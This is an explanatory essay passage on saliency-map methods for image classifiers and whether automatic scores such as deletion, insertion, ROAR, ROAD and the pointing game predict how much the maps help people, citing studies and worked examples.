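# Do automatic scores for saliency maps predict how much the maps help people?

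## What is a saliency map, and in what senses can it be good?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a confidence score for every category it knows. The category with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which compute their scores with millions of learned parameters, so nobody can tell why a classifier gave an answer just by reading the program. A saliency map is a heatmap over the picture that is meant to give part of the reason by showing how much each region influenced a score. A pathologist might want one to see which tissue produced a tumour score, and an engineer might want one to find out why a classifier keeps making the same mistake.

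*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat together. The paper's classifier gave "boxer" a confidence of 0.40 and "tiger cat" a lower one. Its method, also called Grad-CAM, can draw a map for either score. The map for "boxer" highlights the dog but not the cat, and the map for "tiger cat" does the reverse. An older method, Guided Backpropagation, produces two finely detailed maps that look nearly identical. The two methods give a viewer quite different impressions of what mattered to the same classifier in the same photograph, so we need some way to tell a good map from a bad one.

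### How the methods draw their maps

Researchers call a procedure that produces saliency maps an attribution method. The simplest is the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to large image classifiers. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given picture $I$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels. The map shows their size, taking the largest value across the colour channels $k$:

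$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot. Gradient times Input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, much as multiplying a coefficient by a feature's value gives that feature's contribution in a linear model.

Derivatives describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the picture, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so both gradient methods give $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 is what raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline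 $x'$, for pictures usually a black image, and adds up the derivatives along the straight line to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution of $x$ is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels sum to the difference between the classifier's output for the picture and its output for the baseline.

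Gradient maps of real photographs tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to several copies of the picture and averages their gradient maps. Guided Backpropagation instead changes the backward pass through the network, blocking negative signals at each ReLU so that only features that raise the score remain. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the pixels by working backwards through the network, layer by layer. Sundararajan and colleagues object that each pixel's share depends on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can produce different maps.

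Grad-CAM uses the last layer of the network that still records where things are in the picture. That layer contains a stack of small grids $A^k$ (14 by 14 cells in the network of the dog-and-cat example), each showing where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then takes the weighted sum of the grids and sets negative values to zero, which gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. The result is a soft blob when enlarged to the size of the photograph, and it singles out one animal well but shows little detail.

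Two further methods alter the picture and measure how the network's score changes, without using the network's internal workings. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how far the score drops. Extremal Perturbation, from *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), fixes an area, say a tenth of the picture, and searches for the smooth-edged region of that size that keeps the score highest when everything else is blurred. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a porcupine, the score was higher with only about 15% of the picture left unblurred than with the whole picture visible.

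These procedures measure different things. A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, Occlusion measures how much the model's score drops when a region is hidden, and Extremal Perturbation looks for a region that is enough by itself. A region can matter in one of these ways and hardly at all in another. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) says that gradient and activation maps are quick to compute but limited, because high sensitivity in a region does not show that the region is enough evidence for the answer.

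### Three senses of a good map

The first sense is faithfulness, the degree to which a map marks what influenced the classifier. The second is plausibility, the degree to which it marks what a person would have pointed to, whether or not the classifier used it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which deals with language models, makes nearly the same distinction, but defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. It warns that an explanation that is convincing but not faithful may be the worst case. The third sense is helpfulness, which is whether someone does a task better with the map than without it.

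A saliency map can be faithful without being plausible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier trained to tell huskies from wolves on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new pictures, it answered "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. A faithful map for this classifier has to mark the snow. A person asked to mark the wolf would mark the animal itself, so the faithful map is implausible, while a map that outlined the animal would be plausible but hide the fault. The faithful map's usefulness depends on the task, since it helps a great deal with predicting the classifier's next answer but little with naming the animal.

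The snow was planted deliberately, but classifiers also learn misleading cues by accident. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to separate doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Their maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, where a person would more likely have pointed to a coat or a stethoscope. They then found that 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on test pictures rose from 82% to 90%. This is a single case, and the users were the method's own inventors, but the maps helped because they were implausible.

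Much of the field has worked as though faithfulness and plausibility usually go together. Simonyan and colleagues already expected the influential pixels to lie on the object, and entered their gradient maps in a contest for locating objects. That expectation is often reasonable, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out where it fails. In one of their pictures, of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution lands on the leaf, which may well have contributed to the model's answer. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still mixes the two senses. It trains a model to answer questions about images, and treats the overlap between the model's maps and human-drawn boxes as a measure of how faithful the model's reasoning is. Rewarding this overlap may well teach a model to use the right part of the image. But as a test of faithfulness, it would give a low score to a map that correctly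 showed a model relying on the snow around an object.

A faithful explanation is not necessarily helpful. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) give the extreme example of a complete list of a network's parameters, which is a perfectly faithful account of how the network works but which no one could use. They expect the most useful explanations to lie somewhere between such a list and a simple story that is easy to understand but wrong.

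### Helpful for what, and measured how?

The husky example involved two kinds of task. In an image-focused task, a person decides something about the picture, such as which species of bird it shows, whether a tumour is present, or whether the classifier's label is correct. In an AI-focused task, the person works out something about the classifier, such as what it will answer next or whether it relies on a background it should ignore. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, sorted 68 user studies of saliency maps by type of task. Slightly more than half used AI-focused tasks, about 40% used image-focused ones, and a few used both.

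Some researchers distrust AI-focused tasks and call them proxy tasks, since people ordinarily want to make the right decision and don't care about predicting what the software will do. Müller kept these tasks in the review, arguing that developers and safety testers do need to know how a classifier will behave. That seems right, but it means that any claim that a map helps people should specify which people and what they were doing.

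It also matters whether researchers measured task performance or ratings. Human task performance is how accurately or quickly people do the task. A rating is what they say about the map or the classifier, such as how clear it looks or how much they trust it. The original Grad-CAM study measured both. In the first experiment, 43 online workers saw maps for pictures with two kinds of object and had to say which object the map was for. They were right 61% of the time with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation. Both figures are low, since guessing between two objects would average 50%. In the second experiment, 54 workers compared maps from a stronger and a weaker classifier and rated which classifier seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. The stronger one averaged 1.27 with the sharpened Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

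People can perform worse with maps that look better. They named the right object more often with maps from Deconvolution, another early method, than with maps from Guided Backpropagation (53% against 44%), although Selvaraju and colleagues thought the Guided Backpropagation maps were more attractive. Müller cites similar results from other research on explanations, where people often like an explanation that doesn't make them more accurate. Performance is therefore a better test than ratings of whether a map helps people.

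### Why the usual yardstick involves no people

Most papers that propose an attribution method report automatic scores, which a computer calculates without anyone using the map, rather than measuring performance or ratings. Faithfulness scores, such as deletion and insertion, measure how the classifier's confidence changes as the map's highest-ranked pixels are removed or restored. Localization scores, such as the pointing game, check whether the map's peak falls on the object a person has marked.

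There are good reasons for this habit. An automatic score needs no recruitment, no ethics approval and no screening for participants who click at random. Another laboratory can run it again on the same maps and should get the same number. Faithfulness scores do not even need a person to draw boxes around objects, which Colin and colleagues give as the reason for their popularity. And there is a reason of principle: people cannot see what a network used. When a map marks something odd, a viewer has no way to tell whether the method has gone wrong or the classifier has. (Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that automatic tests could tell either, and for that reason derived their method from axioms.)

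Testing saliency maps with people need not be expensive. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 for five to eight minutes and put the cost of testing one method in one scenario at about $50. Even so, such tests are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that of 18,254 papers on explainable AI of every kind, not only saliency maps, 128 (0.7%) had run a human study. The keyword search may have missed some, and Müller found that abstracts often leave out user studies, so the true share may be higher, but it would have to be many times higher for such studies to be common.

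The practice continues. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw maps that do well on deletion and insertion scores. They compared it with eight earlier methods on 50,000 photographs, far more than a study with participants could cover, and blanked out pixels in three ways. With a brief adjustment for each photograph, their method led on six of the eight automatic scores in the main comparison. They recommend attribution maps as an intuitive way for people to understand a model, but their evidence that the new maps are better consists of automatic scores and a set of example pictures.

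Schinagl and colleagues also appeal to plausibility in their examples. For a photograph of impalas, they praise their map for marking the animals' heads, while rival maps spill into the background. That is a merit if the classifier ignored the background, but we can't tell whether it did by looking at the photograph. They also list among the method's limitations that deletion and insertion "remain proxy measures of explanation quality". In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) likewise use pointing-game, deletion and insertion results to support a method for very large medical and industrial images, and they caution that the regions experts annotate may not contain all the evidence a classifier used.

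In Schinagl and colleagues' comparison, the best earlier method scored 0.142 on deletion, where lower is better, and their own method scored 0.122. Does the better score mean that the new method's maps would be more useful to an engineer looking for a fault or a doctor checking a diagnosis?

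## What do deletion, insertion and pointing-game scores measure?

Deletion scores like 0.142 and 0.122 measure how a classifier reacts to altered photographs. We can conclude that a better score means a more helpful map only if we assume something about people, and that assumption is different for deletion, insertion and pointing-game scores.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed both scores. Deletion works like this:

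1. Rank the pixels from the brightest on the map to the darkest.
2. Replace the top few with a constant value, such as black, and run the classifier on the altered picture.
3. Record the probability it now gives to its original answer.
4. Carry on down the ranking until no pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A small area is good, because it means the probability collapsed early. If $x_k$ is the picture after $k$ of $n$ equal steps and $p$ is the probability of the original answer, the area is

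$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_{k-1}) + p(x_k)}{2}$$

Suppose two maps of the same photograph give these probabilities:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

For map A, the average heights of the four strips under the curve are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.075, so the area is about 0.32. For map B they are 0.85, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.175, so the area is about 0.54. Map A has the better deletion score because its area is smaller. Both curves start from the intact photograph and end at the same blank one, so the difference comes entirely from the order in which the pixels were deleted.

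Insertion runs the other way. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the original pixels, brightest first. If $z_k$ is the partly restored picture after $k$ steps, then

$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{p(z_{k-1}) + p(z_k)}{2}$$

and a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues used the two scores to support their own attribution method, also called RISE, which hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier confident. On ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

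They used a blurred canvas for insertion because, when an oval region is restored on a plain one, the classifier may output "balloon" based on the region's outline. Blurring makes such accidents less likely. They blacked pixels out for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Other choices vary between papers. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, describe a version that first divides the curve by its highest value, which would change the scores of maps A and B to 0.35 and 0.60. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), some studies stop after removing 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. These differences make deletion scores hard to compare between papers.

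Deletion and insertion can also score the same map differently. For example, a photograph might show two similar dogs, either of which would be enough for the answer "dog", while the map marks only one. Restoring the marked dog brings the answer back quickly, so the map does well on insertion. But erasing that dog leaves the other in view, so the probability of "dog" barely changes and the map does badly on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that the map's shape matters too, with sharp maps tending to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion.

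A good deletion score means that a map helps someone only if the pixels whose loss hurts the classifier most are also pixels from which a person can work out what they need to know. For the classifier that answered "wolf" wherever there was snow, a map that ranked the snow first should do well on deletion. But an engineer looking at the map still has to realise that the snow matters, and not the paws standing in it, and then predict that the classifier will also label a husky in snow a wolf. Deletion tests neither step. Interpreting a good insertion score the same way requires a similar assumption, that a person can see what makes a region enough for the classifier.

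### The order of the pixels and their brightness

Deletion and insertion use the map only to rank the pixels. Gomez and colleagues showed this with a map for a photograph of a bird. They stretched the map's values by different amounts without changing their order. The four resulting maps had identical deletion and insertion scores, although some were diffuse and others were concentrated on a small spot.

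Suppose a picture is divided into four patches, and one saliency map gives them the values 4, 3, 2 and 1, while another gives them 1000, 3, 2 and 1. On a screen, the first map fades evenly from patch to patch, while the second shows one bright patch and three dark ones. The deletion test removes the patches in the same order for both maps, so they must get the same score. Yet a viewer might well conclude from the first map that all but the last patch play some part, and from the second that a single patch decides everything.

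Gomez and colleagues proposed another score, sparsity, which is a map's highest value divided by its mean after the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 2 for the even map and about 4 for the glowing one. They also tested whether brightness corresponds to influence by correlating each area's brightness with the change in probability when they masked or revealed that area. For five attribution methods on a bird classifier, the correlations were between 0.32 and 0.57 for masking and slightly below zero for revealing, so an area twice as bright often doesn't matter twice as much. They add that nobody has designed these methods to have that property, and that only an experiment with users can show how much it matters.

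One faithfulness score does use the values. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined it, and it also goes by the name muFidelity. The program picks a random set $S$ of pixels, always of the same size, and resets them to a neutral baseline. It notes how far the classifier's output drops and what the map's values for those pixels add up to. After many such draws, it computes the correlation between the two:

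$$\mu_F = \underset{S}{\operatorname{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} g_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \bar{x}})\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, $f$ is the classifier's output, and $x_{S \to \bar{x}}$ is the picture with the pixels in $S$ reset. In the four-patch picture, suppose that resetting the patches lowers the output by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that the drops add up. Over all six pairs of patches, the correlation is 1 for the even map and about 0.78 for the glowing map. So muFidelity gives different scores to two maps that deletion scores the same. But it doesn't measure a map's overall scale, because doubling every value leaves the correlation unchanged.

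A high muFidelity score would indicate that a map helps people if they read brightness as a quantity and could add it up over regions. Both are hard to do when glancing at a heatmap. Bhatt and colleagues score complexity separately, because a map that spreads importance over every feature may be too difficult to understand.

Deletion, insertion and muFidelity are all called faithfulness scores, but they test different things. Deletion tests whether the classifier needs the bright pixels, insertion tests whether those pixels are enough, and muFidelity tests whether each pixel contributes in proportion to its value in the map. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which of these to test. It proves that any two of three related criteria can rank a pair of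 explanations in opposite orders, and argues that whoever picks a score has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

### Removing pixels and retraining

All of these tests run the classifier on pictures with holes or blurs unlike anything in its training. If its confidence falls, the cause may be the loss of evidence it needed or just the strange look of the picture. To measure the effect of that strangeness, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from about 77% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and most of the drop came from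 the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, they replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in every training and test picture, trained five new networks on each altered training set, and measured accuracy on the altered test pictures. A method scores better when accuracy falls further. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, did much better.

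Hooker and colleagues also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell early when they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the informative features.

However, the retrained network is no longer the one the map is meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues accept this drawback, but argue that when accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. When accuracy stays high, the result is harder to interpret. If we erased the snow from the husky and wolf pictures and retrained, the new network could learn to use ears and muzzles instead. Accuracy might then stay high, and a map that had correctly marked the snow would get a bad score.

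Another problem with retraining is that the network can learn to recognise an object from the outline of the hole where it used to be. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on only the shapes of the removed regions. On a collection of small pictures in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. A method that marks objects neatly may therefore do badly on ROAR.

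Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the holes hard to detect. Rong and colleagues found that, with this filling, retraining hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods (the rank correlation was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first), so they skipped it. Testing one method then took about 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. Skipping retraining also means the test again uses the classifier that the map is supposed to explain.

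ROAR and ROAD still favour blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed finished maps with a standard blur, which cannot add information about the classifier. The blurred version got a better ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and a better ROAD score in 78 of 81. A test with no attribution method suggests why. When they removed half of each bird photograph and retrained the networks, accuracy was 71% if the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28% if they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Scattered pixels leave neighbours that carry much the same information, while a solid block can cover a whole head or wing. Removing the pixels that a smooth map ranks highest takes out solid blocks, so a smooth map can score better than a speckled one without being more faithful.

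ROAR indicates help only if people can use the information that a newly trained network needs. This is most plausible for someone learning to identify birds, who wants to know which parts of the picture distinguish the species. ROAR is poorly suited to someone who wants to predict what a particular classifier will do, because it mostly measures what the pictures contain. ROAD relies on the same assumption as deletion, but the classifier's drop in performance is less likely to come from the holes than it is with deletion.

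### The pointing game and overlap scores

Localization scores compare the map with a region that a person has marked. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the simplest, the pointing game. For each kind of object in a picture, the program draws a map and finds its hottest point. If the point lies on a marked object of that kind, it is a hit. The score is

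$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

averaged over the kinds of object. Zhang and colleagues allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, because one rival method produced maps only seven pixels across, too coarse to point precisely. The margin has become a default. In TorchRay, the software library that Fong and colleagues released with Extremal Perturbation, Facebook's *pointing game* code draws a circle with a radius of 15 pixels around the hottest point and counts a hit if any part of the circle touches the object.

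Pointing-game scores need to be compared with a baseline. On a standard set of 4,952 photographs, always pointing at the centre was right 69.5% of the time, because many photographs have a large object in the middle. When Fong and colleagues tested saliency methods on the same photographs, Grad-CAM scored 86.6% on one network and Extremal Perturbation 88.0%, but Deconvolution scored 67.5%, slightly worse than always pointing at the centre. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one other kind of object in view, pointing at the centre was right only about 42% of the time.

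The pointing game ignores everything except the hottest point. Intersection over union takes in the whole marked area. The program keeps the part of the map above some threshold, $M$, and compares it with the human-drawn box $B$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap B|}{|M \cup B|}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If $M$ and $B$ are squares of equal size and one is shifted sideways by half its width, their overlap is half a square and their combined area is one and a half squares, so the score is one third. Weakly supervised localization draws a box around the bright part of the map and counts the map as correct if this box scores above 0.5 against the human-drawn box. The shifted square would fail, although its hottest point could easily be a hit in the pointing game.

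*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) points out that all three scores assume a map for a label should highlight the object with that label. This is an assumption about the classifier, and the scores do not check it. The pointing-game function in another software library, InterpretDL, takes only a map and a box, and "does not need models", according to the library's documentation, *Model Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. If two classifiers relied on quite different evidence but had the same map, they would get the same pointing-game score.

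A map that correctly marked the snow around a wolf would therefore lose credit. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar case as a failure of their method, where the network's attention goes to the tap instead of the sink because the two so often appear together. If the network recognises sinks by their taps, the map is faithful but still counts as a miss. That suits their aim, which was largely to locate objects. When used to evaluate explanations, however, localization scores measure plausibility, and they track faithfulness only where the classifier uses the object itself.

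Making maps more plausible can make them less faithful. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, adjusted a saliency method so that its maps resembled where people had looked. For image classifiers, the maps became more plausible but less faithful. For object detectors, which locate objects as well as identify them, the maps improved in both respects.

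If a person struggles to find the object, a good localization score would indicate that the map helps. That may be the case for a small tumour in a large scan, but it is less likely when someone is deciding whether a dog is a malamute or a husky, because they can already see the dog. The scores are also of little use for judging maps for wrong answers, because the human-drawn boxes mark the object named by the correct label. Nguyen and colleagues therefore computed all three only on pictures the classifier got right, which leaves out the mistakes that an engineer or a doctor would most want a map to reveal.

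## Do the automatic scores agree with one another?

Two scores that rank saliency methods differently cannot both match the order in which the methods help people with a given task. Suppose that deletion ranks Grad-CAM above Integrated Gradients and another faithfulness score ranks them the other way round. If an experiment then shows that engineers predict a classifier's mistakes better with one of the two methods, only one of the scores ranked that method higher. Disagreement between scores therefore limits how well they can all predict human task performance, and measuring it requires no participants. Measuring agreement also shows how far a result about one score applies to the others. If deletion and insertion always ranked methods the same way, a study that compared deletion's rankings with human performance would apply to insertion too.

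### Reliability tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists often measure things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety, and one of their first checks is whether a test gives consistent results. A test that fails this check can't be a good measure of anything, though passing doesn't show that it measures the right thing. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this kind of check to faithfulness scores. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and drew maps for all 10,000 test pictures using the plain gradient, Gradient times Input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation) and SHAP, which divides credit among the pixels by a rule from game theory. As a control they added an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the network.

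One of their scores removes the most important pixels first, as deletion does, and averages the loss of confidence, so a high value is good. Another removes the least important pixels first, and there a low value is good, because removing them should barely reduce the classifier's confidence. A third changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in confidence with the map's value at that pixel. They computed each score twice, replacing pixels with the average colour and then with random colours.

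When the most important pixels were painted over first, Gradient times Input scored best if the paint was the average colour, and SHAP scored best if the colours were random. When the least important pixels were painted over first, the order reversed, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best. An edge detector ranks large areas of flat colour lowest, and painting over them removes little that the classifier could use, so the detector can do well on this score without using any information about the classifier.

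Those rankings are averages over thousands of pictures. To see whether they hold from one picture to the next, Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between the pictures' rankings of the methods and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every picture gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and the edge detector had helped by regularly coming last. Without it the same score reached 0.37, and with random colours 0.13. So the method that wins on average may well not have the best map for the next picture, which is the one a doctor or an engineer will actually be looking at.

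The scores also agreed poorly with each other. Across pictures, the one-pixel score correlated with most-important-first removal at between 0.00 and 0.34, depending on the attribution method. The two orders of removal correlated at between 0.11 and 0.77, but a high value is good on one and bad on the other, so maps that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. This is probably because the classifier loses confidence on some pictures whichever pixels are removed. Even the same score correlated with itself at only 0.57 to 0.77 when computed with the two kinds of replacement colour.

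Tomsett and colleagues tested one small network and offer their results as an illustration, not a general law. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, ran the same kind of test on a different family of scores and got better results. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from a target class, and measured what share of a map's positive values fell on those two. With ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for squares of tabby cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for squares drawn from all the classes in ImageNet. With VGG-11, a smaller network, alpha stayed below 0.6. Reliability therefore depends on the network and the pictures as well as the score.

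Fresz and colleagues defined six more scores that take a map's negative values into account. On ImageNet, alpha for these scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.85. But when they looked over the results, they saw that different scores usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them. They point out that a map marking a single pixel could get a perfect score without helping anyone. A score can therefore be fairly consistent and still measure something people have no use for.

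### Insertion, deletion and the classifier's confidence

A larger study, *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022), compared the scores that most papers report, using 12 networks, nine attribution methods and 2,000 photographs for each network. Five of the networks were standard, five were "robust", meaning trained on pictures altered to fool them, and two were trained on both altered and unaltered pictures.

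On photographs that the networks classified correctly, the pointing game and weakly supervised localization had a rank correlation of 0.82, as expected, since both compare the map with the same human-drawn box. Both correlated only weakly with the faithfulness scores, insertion and deletion (−0.10 to 0.18). Insertion and deletion correlated with each other at 0.86, but because a lower deletion score is better, this means that maps that did well on insertion tended to do badly on deletion.

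Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to the networks' confidence, which averaged 0.78 to 0.90 for the standard networks and 0.41 to 0.66 for the robust ones. If one network's deletion curve starts at 0.90 and has an area of 0.32, a network half as confident at every step has a curve with an area of 0.16. The second network's map seems twice as good, although the pixels were removed in the same order and had the same relative effect. On insertion, the same halving makes the map seem half as good. The correlation between confidence and deletion score was 0.88 across network averages and 0.78 across single pictures. For a photograph of a pay phone, a standard and a robust version of the same network had similar-looking maps, but the robust network's map scored better on deletion and the standard network's map scored better on insertion. Dividing each curve by its highest value, as in the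 variant that Gomez and colleagues describe, would remove much of this effect.

This problem is smaller for ordinary benchmarks. Nourelahi and colleagues got the 0.86 by pooling maps from different networks and pictures, whereas a benchmark usually compares methods on the same network and pictures, so the starting confidence is the same for every method. When they averaged over ten networks and compared eight methods, Grad-CAM and RISE were in the top three on all four scores. The problem is serious for anyone who compares maps across networks. It could also mislead a study that tests, picture by picture, whether people do better with maps that have good deletion scores, because the deletion score may mostly reflect how sure the classifier was.

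### What takes the place of the removed pixels

Tomsett and colleagues changed which method scored best by changing the replacement colour, and there are many more options than the two they compared. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, describe options from filling in the mean to inpainting, where a program generates plausible content for the gap. A study of breast scans shows that the choice can matter a great deal.

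In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that sorts MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. A vision transformer cuts each image into patches and uses "attention" weights that set how much each patch contributes to the processing of the others. They removed patches in four ways. Three paint over the patch with black, white or the darkest value in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the patch out of the network's computation, so nothing has to take its place. They removed 5% of the patches at a time, most important first, and computed deletion scores for 116 test scans. The table gives the scores, where lower is better, for a random map and for four methods that draw a separate map for each diagnosis.

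| Patches replaced by | Random map | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | Grad-SAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.377 | 0.388 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method scored 0.346 and a random map 0.355 (lower is better). Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods scored 0.336 and the random map 0.512, a gap about 20 times as wide. The black was darker than anything in the test scans, so the patches probably disrupted the network wherever they were placed. The random map's score supports this, since it falls from 0.512 to 0.355 just because the patches are black.

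Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how one removes the patches, but their figures support a narrower claim. The same two methods lead in every row. First place moves from Gradient Attention Rollout to Grad-CAM and then to a tie, but the differences between the two are well within the margin of error. How one removes the patches mostly affects whether the test can tell the methods apart at all. With black patches, the order is close to random, so someone who picked a method from that row would have little reason to expect its maps to be more faithful than the others, let alone more helpful.

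Another choice, whether to average maps over the diagnoses, affected the ranking more. Two of the seven methods, Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout, produce the same map for every diagnosis. To compare them fairly with the rest, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each of the other methods' maps over the three diagnoses. This raised Grad-CAM's deletion score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475 and moved the method from joint first to last, not much better than the random map. The study covers one task, and the network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. As they argue, a map can be faithful to a poor classifier, but they leave open whether the same methods would rank highest on a better one.

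Better ways of filling in the removed pixels can resolve some of these conflicts. The ranking of saliency methods can reverse depending on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. Rong and colleagues traced much of this reversal to the shape of the removed areas, which gives a retrained network clues to the answer. When they filled in those areas with the ROAD procedure, the two removal orders gave consistent rankings of Integrated Gradients and its smoothed variants.

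### Maps built to fool a score

A direct way to test a score is to apply it to a map that is useless by design. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) does this with Average Drop, a common faithfulness score. Average Drop multiplies the picture by the map, which darkens regions where the map's values are low, and records the percentage by which the classifier's confidence falls. A smaller drop means a better score. The paper's useless map, Fake-CAM, is 1 everywhere except the top left pixel, which is 0. Multiplying a picture by it changes almost nothing, so the confidence hardly moves and Fake-CAM scores well.

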